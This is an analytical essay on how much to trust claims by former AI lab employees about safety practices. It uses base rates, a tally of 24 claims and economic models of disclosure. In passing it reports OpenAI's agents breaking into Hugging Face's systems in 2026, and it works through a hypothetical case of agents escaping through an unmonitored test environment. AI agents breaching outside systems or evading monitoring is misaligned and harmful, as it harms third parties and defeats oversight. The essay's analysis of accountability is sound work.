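| Internal reports at employers, 2025 | Employer | At least partly correct, out of reports with a verdict (median employer) | 44% |
| The same, named and anonymous | Employer | As above | 50% and 34% |
| Internal reports on product quality and safety, 2025 | Employer | As above, pooled across employers | 69% |
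| Internal reports of retaliation, 2025 | Employer | As above, pooled across employers | 16% |
| Nuclear reactor concerns, 2020–2024 | Regulator | Substantiated concerns (five-year average) | 22% |
| Nuclear materials concerns, 2020–2024 | Regulator | Substantiated concerns (five-year average) | 47% |
| Aircraft safety complaints since 2020 | Regulator | Violations found, out of all complaints | 8.5% |
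| US federal employees' disclosures, 2022–2025 | Accused agency, after outside screening | At least partly correct, out of agency verdicts | 66% |
| SEC tips, 2025 | Regulator | People paid, out of tips received that year | 0.2% |

Claims about AI labs most resemble the concerns about nuclear reactors. In both cases, people with specialist knowledge describe safety practices at a large company that runs a hazardous technology, and the company holds most of the evidence. Product safety reports are about a similar subject, but an employer can confirm a faulty batch without embarrassing its chief executive, whereas Leike, Robinson and Coxon were criticising decisions made by senior leaders.

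Still, 22 percent is probably too low a starting point for an observation claim by a former lab employee. The reactor figure includes discrimination complaints, which are very hard to prove. If a quarter of the concerns were discrimination complaints and none were confirmed, the rate for the rest would be 22 ÷ 75, or 29 percent. The figure also counts a true claim as a failure if nobody could prove it. A former employee who makes a specific accusation under their own name, knowing that the company can answer it, has probably taken more care than the average complainant.

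The 66 percent confirmation rate for federal employees is a reasonable upper limit for former AI lab staff, because the Office of Special Counsel refers a disclosure only after finding a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing. A post on X has had no such screening, though a newspaper investigation whose reporters have seen internal documents has had something closer to it.

When a named former employee makes a specific claim about safety practices they observed, a sensible starting estimate is about a 40 percent chance that the claim is true. Someone who gives more weight to the nuclear data could defend 30 percent, and someone who thinks investigators miss many true claims could defend 55 percent. If reporters have checked the claim against internal documents, 60 percent or a little more would be fair. These estimates should change as the record of claims about AI labs grows.

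A substantiation rate already reflects the fact that someone made a claim, because every case it counts began with one. An outsider who starts with a rate of 40 percent shouldn't raise that estimate merely because a former employee has made a claim. Further details can justify a change, such as a dated message, a second witness who saw the event independently, or a reply in which the company denies everything except the central point.

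The starting point also applies only to claims that an investigator could check. Nuclear inspectors don't rule on whether the industry will have a meltdown within ten years, so these figures give no base rate for Coxon's warning or Hubinger's estimate. For claims about an employer's motives, the nearest figure is the 16 percent for retaliation. If Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that OpenAI had dismissed them for raising safety concerns, that figure would be a reason to expect that they couldn't prove it. It would not mean an 84 percent chance that OpenAI's explanation was right, because the employers accused of retaliation reached those verdicts themselves.

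## How claims by former AI lab staff have held up

The starting estimate of 40 percent comes from nuclear plants, company hotlines and government offices. The AI labs' own record would be a better guide, but apparently no one has published a count of how many claims by former lab staff later proved right. The OpenAI Files, which Fortune covered in June 2025, collect many allegations against OpenAI without scoring their accuracy. A tally of 24 claims can fill some of the gap, and anyone can redo it under different rules.

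Each entry is a single claim, since people can be right about one thing and wrong about another. The speaker must be named and must have left the company or been on the way out. Former directors and executives count. The verdicts are:

- *Confirmed*: published documents or an admission bear the claim out.
- *Supported*: at least one other person with first-hand knowledge says the same.
- *Disputed*: the other side rejects the claim or has not conceded it, and the evidence leaves it open.
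- *Refuted*: documents or well-placed witnesses contradict it.
- *Untestable*: no evidence available now could settle it.

Documents don't always settle a dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an example from *The New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation. According to notes from the time, Holden Karnofsky, then a director of OpenAI, voted against its new for-profit structure. OpenAI replied with the minutes, which record an abstention. But someone allegedly changed his vote in those minutes, so they would record an abstention whether or not the allegation is true. The company has better evidence from employees who remember him abstaining.

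### The GPT-4 test in India

The best-documented case began with a *New York Times* article of June 4, 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted in its original form. In it, Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before public release. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He added that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

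Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

On that evidence, a careful reader might well have sided with Microsoft, because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, while Shaw spoke for the company that ran the test. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, noted that this was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the article and that Microsoft denied it. Platformer was sympathetic to the former employees but found their charges thin.

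Microsoft then changed its answer. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, reported on June 7 that the company had admitted after publication that Kokotajlo was telling the truth.

Some later accounts give a different date for Microsoft's confirmation. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says Microsoft confirmed the test only after the *New Yorker* article of April 2026. That can't be right, because the Transformer issue that reports the admission also covers the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter as that week's news. Microsoft confirmed the test that month, within three days of the denial. Madhyamam probably mistook the *New Yorker*'s retelling for a new disclosure.

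A complaint posted long before the dispute over safety boards supports part of the story. On November 23, 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post still online in February 2023, after the new Bing had disturbed users elsewhere with similar replies, but couldn't verify the conversation.

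Microsoft acknowledged at that point that it had tested a chatbot in India, and Semafor criticised it for not disclosing this earlier. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* quotes a statement in which the company called Sydney an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models". This may have been true of the first tests, in late 2020, but readers would not have guessed from it that a later test used GPT-4. Microsoft wrote in a separate policy document that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them to review GPT-4. This could also be true even if an earlier test had skipped those processes.

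The admission supports some of Kokotajlo's claims better than others. Microsoft ran the test, it used an early GPT-4, and the board had not approved it. The claim that the board then did nothing relies on accounts from former OpenAI staff. Jacob Hilton, a researcher there at the time, told *The New Yorker* that the episode was "kind of completely ignored", but he had signed the same open letter as Kokotajlo and the two may have discussed it. One skipped review can't establish Kokotajlo's wider conclusion that safety procedures rarely slowed anything down.

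The admission also does not show that the test was dangerous. Users got some unpleasant replies from a chatbot. The case matters because two companies had agreed on a safeguard and one of them released a model without it.

### Computing power for the superalignment team

Leike's complaint about computing power has held up well, though OpenAI has never published the figures that would confirm it. By late May 2024, Fortune (2024) had listed the broken promise of computing power among the company's recent embarrassments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, also said that OpenAI had broken the promise, and that the promise had helped to recruit people.

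The most exact figures came two years later, when four people who had worked on or closely with the superalignment team told *The New Yorker* that it received 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for products that made money.

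The two percentages measure different things. OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, while the four people were describing a share of the company's total. Two percent of that total would equal the pledged amount only if the total had grown tenfold, which is unlikely because the team lasted less than a year. The four-year period is a better defence, since OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of the computing power later, but it dissolved the team before anyone could find out.

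The witnesses are not fully independent, because they all wanted more resources for the same work, and Leike may be one of the four. I still count his claim as supported, because several people gave a figure for the shortfall and OpenAI could refute them by publishing its allocation records.

### Testing GPT-4o

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. One anonymous source said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and that "we basically failed at the process". The tally does not include this case because the sources were anonymous.

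A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, conceded that the schedule had been tight and was not the best way to do it. But he said in the article, carried by the Sun Journal, that the team had the full support of top executives. He also said OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the new one showed anything alarming. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

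Both sides therefore agree that the testing was rushed but disagree about whether it was adequate. A one-week test can be enough if staff have prepared well and managers are willing to cancel the launch. To judge whether this test was adequate, an outsider would need to know which tests the team dropped or shortened, and neither side has said.

### Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking information. He gave his version on a podcast that June, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarised it with timestamps. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against espionage, especially by China. After a major security incident, he shared it with members of the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. When the company dismissed him, he said, someone told him the memo was the reason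 it was "a firing and not a warning". He said the leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts.

More than a week later, Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI, a point he repeated several times. OpenAI denied the claim in July, when *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology, and that the company had told its staff and board but not the public. OpenAI said that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his dismissal, and that it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

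The *Times* report of the hack shows that worrying about OpenAI's security was reasonable, but it doesn't confirm Aschenbrenner's sequence of events. He says the incident came after his memo, while OpenAI says it came before he worked there. Either there were two incidents, or one side has the order wrong. The report also adds almost no evidence for his claim about why he lost his job.

Aschenbrenner refused to sign the exit papers, although he says signing would have brought him close to a million dollars in equity. Like Kokotajlo's refusal, this supports his sincerity. Minutes of his dismissal meeting, if they exist, would be far more useful.

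### Claims that rest on a legal or scientific judgement

Suchir Balaji, who had spent almost four years at OpenAI, told *The New York Times* in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work. OpenAI doesn't dispute that it trained on copyrighted work, but says American law allows this as fair use. In December 2023, it had told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

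Balaji was not a lawyer, and his years at the company gave him no special authority on that question. Judges have reached mixed conclusions in similar cases. In June 2025, one ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Another ruled for Meta the same week but suggested that many authors with better evidence of lost sales would win. Balaji died in November 2024, so lawyers can no longer question him about what he saw.

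When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, he wrote in a parting message to colleagues that its economic research team was at risk of becoming the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Windows Central used the phrase in the headline of *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks*. The message is better evidence than a remark to a reporter because its readers knew the team's work and could contradict him. People familiar with the team also told *Wired* that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, but they were anonymous and could have included Cunningham.

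Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, because it was an actor in the world and not only a research institution. He was defending a change of emphasis, and Cunningham might describe the change in much the same way. The useful evidence would be drafts that the company shelved or softened, with the reasons managers gave, because a list of published papers would show only what the company approved.

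Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences, is even harder to assess. Lemoine, a Google engineer, made the claim publicly in June 2022 while on paid leave, and he released a transcript in which LaMDA described a fear of being switched off. Google replied that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them, and it dismissed him in July.

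Nobody disputes that LaMDA produced text of this kind. But a program trained on vast amounts of human writing would produce it whether or not it felt anything, so the transcript is almost no evidence either way. Most researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, and I agree that he had no good evidence. Still, his claim hasn't been refuted, because there is no accepted test for sentience that LaMDA could fail.

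### Cases at Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI

In an earlier case, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, said in December 2020 that the company had fired her after a conflict over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. She had set conditions for staying, managers refused them, and the company ended her employment immediately. The emails are consistent with both descriptions, so publishing more of them would probably not settle the dispute.

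The clearest case at Meta is that of Yann LeCun, a senior scientist who left at the end of 2025 to found his own company. He soon told the *Financial Times* that results for Meta's Llama 4 models had been "fudged a little bit", with different versions used for different tests. Meta's launch material supports the claim about different versions, since it shows that Meta entered an "experimental" chat version in a popular ranking. The ranking's operators complained that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta had denied training the models on the test questions, a more serious charge that LeCun did not make.

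In 2021, Frances Haugen supported her disclosures about Facebook, now part of Meta, with thousands of pages of internal documents. Her disclosures are not in the tally because they mainly concerned a social network, but they show what a former employee can prove by taking documents, though doing so carries considerable legal risk.

Coxon is the main case from Anthropic. His charge that the companies are racing has had some support from people with no reason to embarrass their employers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) set his departure beside a post from two days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Pachocki could believe that and still think OpenAI is acting responsibly, so Coxon's central judgement remains open.

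The best-known accounts from xAI are anonymous. Former employees told *The Verge* in February 2026 that safety there was "a dead org". Elon Musk, who runs the company, answered that safety was everyone's job. He was defending the lack of a separate safety department more than denying the claim, and his answer leaves open how much safety work anyone was doing.

### Claims that failed

None of the 24 claims has clearly been refuted. The closest case involves anonymous insiders. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, news reports said that staff had warned the directors about a breakthrough called Q* and that the warning had contributed to the decision. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later called the reports of its influence "totally false" in the podcast episode *Helen Toner*. Her denial is strong evidence because she knew what the directors had discussed, and a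 dangerous breakthrough would have made her own decision easier to defend.

### Testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He later sued, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed the charity he helped fund, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Several former insiders had to repeat their accounts under oath, where lying is a crime and opposing lawyers can question them.

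The testimony closest to safety practice came from Murati, in a video deposition. According to TokenFeed, a lawyer asked her whether Altman had told the truth when he said OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new GPT model did not need review by the deployment safety board, and she answered no. She said she had checked with Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account differed from Altman's, and had made sure the board reviewed the model.

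The safety review took place, although people sometimes describe it as skipped. Murati alleges that Altman gave her false information that could have led to it being skipped. She knows first-hand what both men told her, but not what the legal department had told Altman. He might have lied or misunderstood a lawyer, and an email from the department would help show which.

Her evidence is consistent with what she reportedly said before she had her own company to promote. Fortune relayed a report that in 2023 she told staff she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". But that shows only that she already distrusted him, which could have affected how she understood an ambiguous remark.

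Toner made her main claims two years before the trial. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said that the board got no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, reported both accusations as part of a wider argument about whether safety-minded researchers would still want to work at OpenAI.

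Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety did not drive Altman's dismissal. His reply doesn't answer either accusation, since directors can lack information without dismissing anyone over it. The review is also of little help to outsiders because, as Tech Brew noted, it produced no written report.

Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave evidence that matched Toner's on the ChatGPT launch. She also said that the directors could not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions. The two women had acted together against Altman and had years to discuss it, so their shared opinion of him should count as little more than one. Their accounts of whether anyone told them about the launch count separately, because each knew that directly. The claim that "the board" was not told is too broad, because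 Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were also directors and obviously knew.

McCauley had a separate complaint about the Indian test. She told *The New Yorker* that an employee pulled her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, was the witness most like the researchers in the rest of the tally. She was on the AGI readiness team that Brundage led. She testified that the company had changed from a research organisation where people often talked about safety into one focused on products, and she gave the Indian test as an example of a missed safeguard.

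She conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that building AGI would take a great deal of money, which was the company's main defence for becoming more commercial. She also said that the model in the Indian test had not itself posed a huge risk, and that she was concerned about setting a precedent for more powerful systems. She agreed, as a speculative opinion, that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

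Those answers make Campbell more credible, because Musk's side had called her as a witness and each concession hurt its case. They also make her broad complaint precise: the companies bypassed a rule, little harm followed, and she feared what would happen if they did it again with a stronger model. Published essays rarely include such qualifications, because nobody makes the author answer the obvious objections.

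Musk's story is also an account given after leaving, and it deserves the same scrutiny as the others. Mowshowitz is scathing about Altman's honesty, but he judged Altman's account of the falling-out with Musk to be more accurate than Musk's.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The verdict did not decide any claim about safety, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can cite it as evidence of whether the former staff's testimony was accurate.

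### The tally

| Kind | Claim and date | Reply | Later evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Former OpenAI staff: exit papers threatened vested equity (May 2024) | Altman: OpenAI never took any back | Leaked papers; OpenAI dropped the terms | Confirmed |
| Observation | Kokotajlo: unapproved GPT-4 test in India (June 2024) | Microsoft denied it | Microsoft's admission | Confirmed |
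| Observation | Balaji: OpenAI trained on copyrighted work (October 2024) | It was fair use | OpenAI's statement to the House of Lords | Confirmed |
| Observation | Brundage: OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, sharing lessons (March 2025) | None known | OpenAI's posts from 2019 | Confirmed |
| Observation | Adler: OpenAI dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models (April 2025) | None known | Old and new versions of its safety framework | Confirmed |
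| Observation | LeCun: Meta used different Llama 4 versions for different tests (January 2026) | Meta had denied a different charge | Meta's launch material | Confirmed |
| Observation | Leike: his team struggled to get computing power (May 2024) | OpenAI denies reserving better chips for products | Four people put the share at 1–2% | Supported |
| Observation | Toner: no advance notice of ChatGPT (May 2024) | Taylor cited an outside review | McCauley's testimony | Supported |
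| Observation | Aschenbrenner: a security incident followed his memo (June 2024) | It happened before he joined | Report of a hack in 2023 | Disputed |
| Observation | Kokotajlo: nearly half the AGI safety staff had left (August 2024) | General statement about safety | Eight named leavers | Disputed |
| Observation | Murati: Altman wrongly said a model needed no review (2026) | None known | Her account of Kwon's answer | Disputed |
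| Observation | Robinson: a training run continued for hours after an alarm (October 2026) | OpenAI did not address it | None | Disputed |
| Observation | Liguori: links vanished from Google's internal channels (October 2026) | None known | None | Disputed |
| Judgement | Lemoine: LaMDA was sentient (June 2022) | Google: the evidence was against it | No accepted test | Untestable |
| Judgement | Leike: safety took a back seat to products (May 2024) | Altman: "we have a lot more to do" | No agreed standard | Untestable |
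| Judgement | Balaji: the training was illegal (October 2024) | It was fair use | Mixed rulings in other cases | Disputed |
| Judgement | Cunningham: economic research was becoming advocacy (2025) | Kwon: build solutions too | Anonymous accounts | Disputed |
| Judgement | Coxon: neither lab acts responsibly (September 2026) | Hubinger agreed with him | No agreed standard | Untestable |
| Judgement | Robinson: the culture is broken (October 2026) | OpenAI slows down when it needs to | No agreed standard | Untestable |
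| Motive | Gebru: Google fired her over her criticism (December 2020) | She resigned | Emails consistent with both | Disputed |
| Motive | Aschenbrenner: OpenAI fired him because of his memo (June 2024) | OpenAI denied it | None | Disputed |
| Motive | Korbak: his dealings with METR led to his dismissal (October 2026) | He broke information rules | None | Disputed |
| Forecast | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of AGI by 2027 (June 2024) | None known | Too early, and definitions differ | Untestable |
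| Forecast | Robinson: failures will grow in scale (October 2026) | OpenAI will keep models manageable | Too early | Untestable |

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made a claim that is a good example of one outsiders can check for themselves, in this case by comparing the two versions of the framework. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, he allowed that people could disagree about whether testing fine-tuned models (models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose) was necessary. He asked only that OpenAI be clearer about having backed off. Brundage's complaint about GPT-2 was just as narrow, and Fortune (2025) noted that he praised most of OpenAI's post.

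The entry on safety staff is weaker than it may look. Fortune reported that OpenAI responded to Kokotajlo's figure by saying it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach. That response neither confirmed nor denied the figure, and the eight departed staff who have been named are fewer than his claim implies.

Documents, admissions or other witnesses back eight of the 13 observation claims (62 percent) and none of the 11 other claims. Some of this gap comes from the rules, since no document could confirm a judgement without an agreed standard. The gap does not show that the judgements are wrong.

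The 62 percent is also too high for most practical purposes, because it includes claims by Balaji, Brundage, Adler and LeCun about things outsiders could already look up. Of the nine claims about private events, four have proved right and five are still unresolved. That is 44 percent, close to the 40 percent from other fields. If the nine were a random sample, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 73 percent, so the tally doesn't justify changing the starting estimate much.

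I find it more informative that all four settled private claims held up. If such claims were right only half the time, four in a row would hold up one time in 16. This record is mild evidence that an open claim is more likely to be hard to prove than false. But the claims are not independent, since Kokotajlo was involved in two of them.

Readers can't use the tally to rank the companies. Nineteen of the 24 claims are about OpenAI alone, one is about both OpenAI and Anthropic, and none is about xAI. OpenAI may have had more lapses than its rivals, but it has also had more departures and more press attention than any other lab, as well as a boardroom crisis and a lawsuit that forced people to testify.

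### Why famous claims are the ones that get settled

On the afternoon of June 4, 2024, an honest coder would have marked the India claim as disputed, or even refuted. Its status changed to confirmed because Microsoft corrected its denial, which had just appeared in one of the world's most widely read newspapers. If Kokotajlo had made the same claim on a little-known blog, Microsoft might never have denied or checked it, and the claim would now be in the table beside Liguori's missing links.

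Publicity therefore increases the chance that someone settles a claim, whichever way it turns out. True claims are also more likely to be publicised. Good reporters look for documents and second witnesses before they publish, so some false claims never appear and can't be counted. And some claims become famous because someone has confirmed them, as happened when leaked documents backed up what former staff said about OpenAI's exit terms.

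For an obscure claim, such as a former contractor's post with a few hundred readers, a lack of confirmation or denial means almost nothing, because nobody has looked into it.

### Why a later accident is weak confirmation

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, two years after Leike and Kokotajlo had criticized OpenAI's culture. The breach should make an outsider slightly more confident that they were right. How much more depends on how often a careful company would have such an accident.

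Suppose that a careless lab running huge numbers of agents has an 80 percent chance of a serious public incident within two years, and a careful one has a 50 percent chance. These figures are invented, but the careful lab's chance can't be tiny, because the technology is new and every large lab is giving agents more freedom. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. If an incident happened, someone who had thought the lab equally likely to be careless or careful would raise their estimate that it was careless to only about 62 percent.

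A specific warning that came true would be stronger evidence. Suppose a former employee had written in 2025 that agents in a particular test environment could reach the open internet and that nobody was watching them at night. If agents then escaped by that route at night, the match would be hard to explain by luck. If the chance of such an escape was 40 percent if the warning was sound and 4 percent if it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and someone who had been 50 percent confident that the warning was sound would become about 91 percent confident.

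None of the complaints from 2024 came that close. Leike wrote about computing power and priorities. Aschenbrenner worried about infiltration by spies, whereas the Hugging Face case involved OpenAI's own agents getting out. Many of the staff, managers and systems had also changed by 2026, so a bad culture in 2024 would only partly explain an accident in 2026.

A company's actions after an accident can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes concern that this would dilute oversight. It may have, but OpenAI might also have made the change because it concluded from the breach that every team needed its own safety staff. Only the later budgets, staffing and authority of those groups would show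 whether the change weakened oversight or spread it across teams.

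## How far to trust companies' denials and executives' accounts

Microsoft's reversal over the Indian test showed that a large company can flatly deny something true. But critics are sometimes wrong too, so outsiders can't ignore companies' replies. They can weigh a reply by asking what the company would have to take back if its critic later produced documents.

A company makes no specific claim when it praises its own record in general terms. OpenAI responded to Kokotajlo's figure for departed safety staff by saying that it was proud of its record, which it could have said whether the true share was 5 percent or 50 percent. A company also claims very little when it attacks a critic's motive. OpenAI has called Musk's lawsuit an attempt to hold back a competitor, which may well be true but has no bearing on what Altman told his directors.

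A narrow denial rejects only one detail of an accusation. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better chips for its products, but that denial doesn't address the claim that the superalignment team's share of computing power was 1 to 2 percent. Press staff and lawyers usually read the whole accusation before they answer, so the parts they don't dispute deserve attention, unless a reporter has printed only one sentence of a longer reply.

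A specific denial is one that records could refute, such as Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 accusations against a company are true, and that the company specifically denies 10 percent of the true ones and 60 percent of the false ones. It answers the rest with generalities. It would then specifically deny 4 true accusations and 36 false ones, so an accusation it specifically denied would have a 10 percent chance of being true. It would give vague answers to 36 true accusations and 24 false ones, so an accusation it answered vaguely would have a 60 percent chance of being true.

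A vague answer is weaker evidence when it comes from a company that never discusses staff matters or is in the middle of a lawsuit. Ten percent is probably too low after a specific denial, because Microsoft's was the only specific denial in the tally later shown to be true or false, and it was false. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it suggests that companies sometimes deny things without checking, or think being wrong will do them little harm.

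### Why praise carries so little information

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their standard example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the listener acts on a best guess of that number. The speaker wants the guess to exceed the true number by a fixed amount *b*, the bias.

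Suppose the number is how safe a lab is. If outsiders believed exact figures, every lab would exaggerate, and outsiders would learn to ignore such figures. A less precise claim can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, a lab can credibly tell outsiders whether it is above or below 0.3, and they then guess the midpoint of that range, 0.65 or 0.15. A lab at exactly 0.3 wants them to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which message it sends. A lab below 0.3 does better by admitting it, because the other message would make outsiders guess even higher than it wants.

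The largest number of distinct messages, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, where *b* is the bias. When the bias is 0.25 or more, *N* is 1 and the listener learns nothing.

Nobody can measure an AI lab's bias on this scale, but it is probably large, because a lab gains customers, recruits and freedom from regulation by seeming safe. General praise from a spokesperson should therefore barely change anyone's mind. A lab also has some interest in the truth coming out, since a catastrophe would ruin it too, which may be why it sometimes admits to problems.

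### When disclosure brings out the truth

Documents are harder to fake than praise. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a seller who can hide evidence but can't falsify it, and found that a sceptical buyer still learns everything. Suppose five labs score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test. If all stay silent, outsiders guess the average, 60, so the labs with 80 and 100 publish. The average of the other three is 40, so the lab with 60 publishes. The average of the last two is 30, so the lab with 40 publishes, and everyone knows that the silent lab scored 20.

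This works only if outsiders know that each lab has a score and assume the worst about a missing score. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that competition can protect outsiders who are less shrewd or know less, but under a demanding condition. Whenever the outsiders are about to make the wrong decision, some informed party must prefer the right one and be able to prove the facts behind it.

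AI labs rarely meet that condition, because the people who want the facts out usually don't have the proof. Former staff leave the documents behind and sign confidentiality agreements. Rival labs would gain from exposing each other, but they seldom know what happens inside another company, and they all lose if the public decides that none of them is safe. Members of Congress can send letters asking for information, but companies don't have to answer them. Representative Greg Casar (2026) told OpenAI that its reply about the summer's security incidents was insufficient because the company had not released the logs he requested.

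Outsiders often don't know what a company's answer leaves out. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later letter in which lawmakers cited *New York Times* reporting that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's earlier answer to Casar didn't mention these warnings, and a reader who had never heard of them couldn't have known that they were missing.

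The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this unravelling stops if the silent party might have nothing to disclose. Labs can also have good reasons for silence. A full log of a break-in could help the next attacker, so a lab that had done nothing wrong might still refuse to publish one.

Outside auditors can supply proof, but the company may choose what they see. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), also citing *The New York Times*, complained that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside audit of the Hugging Face breach and limited its data to one week. Outsiders later found more. The audit could be accurate about that week and still mislead readers about the summer as a whole.

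Lawsuits come closest to meeting the condition, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. *Musk v. Altman* produced testimony from Murati and Campbell this way. But litigants look for evidence that helps their case, and Musk's case was about a charity's purpose. Safety was a side issue.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Both sides in the October 2026 dispute have made claims that documents could settle, and most of those documents belong to OpenAI. The three researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

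They had also campaigned to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can read the reasoning a model writes as it works and catch bad behaviour there. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible.

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on October 1. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the three researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling" such information but did not say what they had shared.

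A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their reply to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny being the source of a September article in *The Information* about a less monitorable technique behind the Astra model, and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

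Each gave a different version of the reason they heard on the way out:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports, said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any.
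- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's answers became somewhat broader. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. "Beyond" suggests that some of it did concern that work, which would fit what Korbak says he heard, though the word is NPR's paraphrase. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an October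 9 statement in which the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", but OpenAI did not publish the investigation.

More details came out later that month. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. Redwood had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who work on security often use them by habit, but they also delete what would be the best evidence that no leak happened. The company had reasons to be nervous at the time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive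 meeting room.

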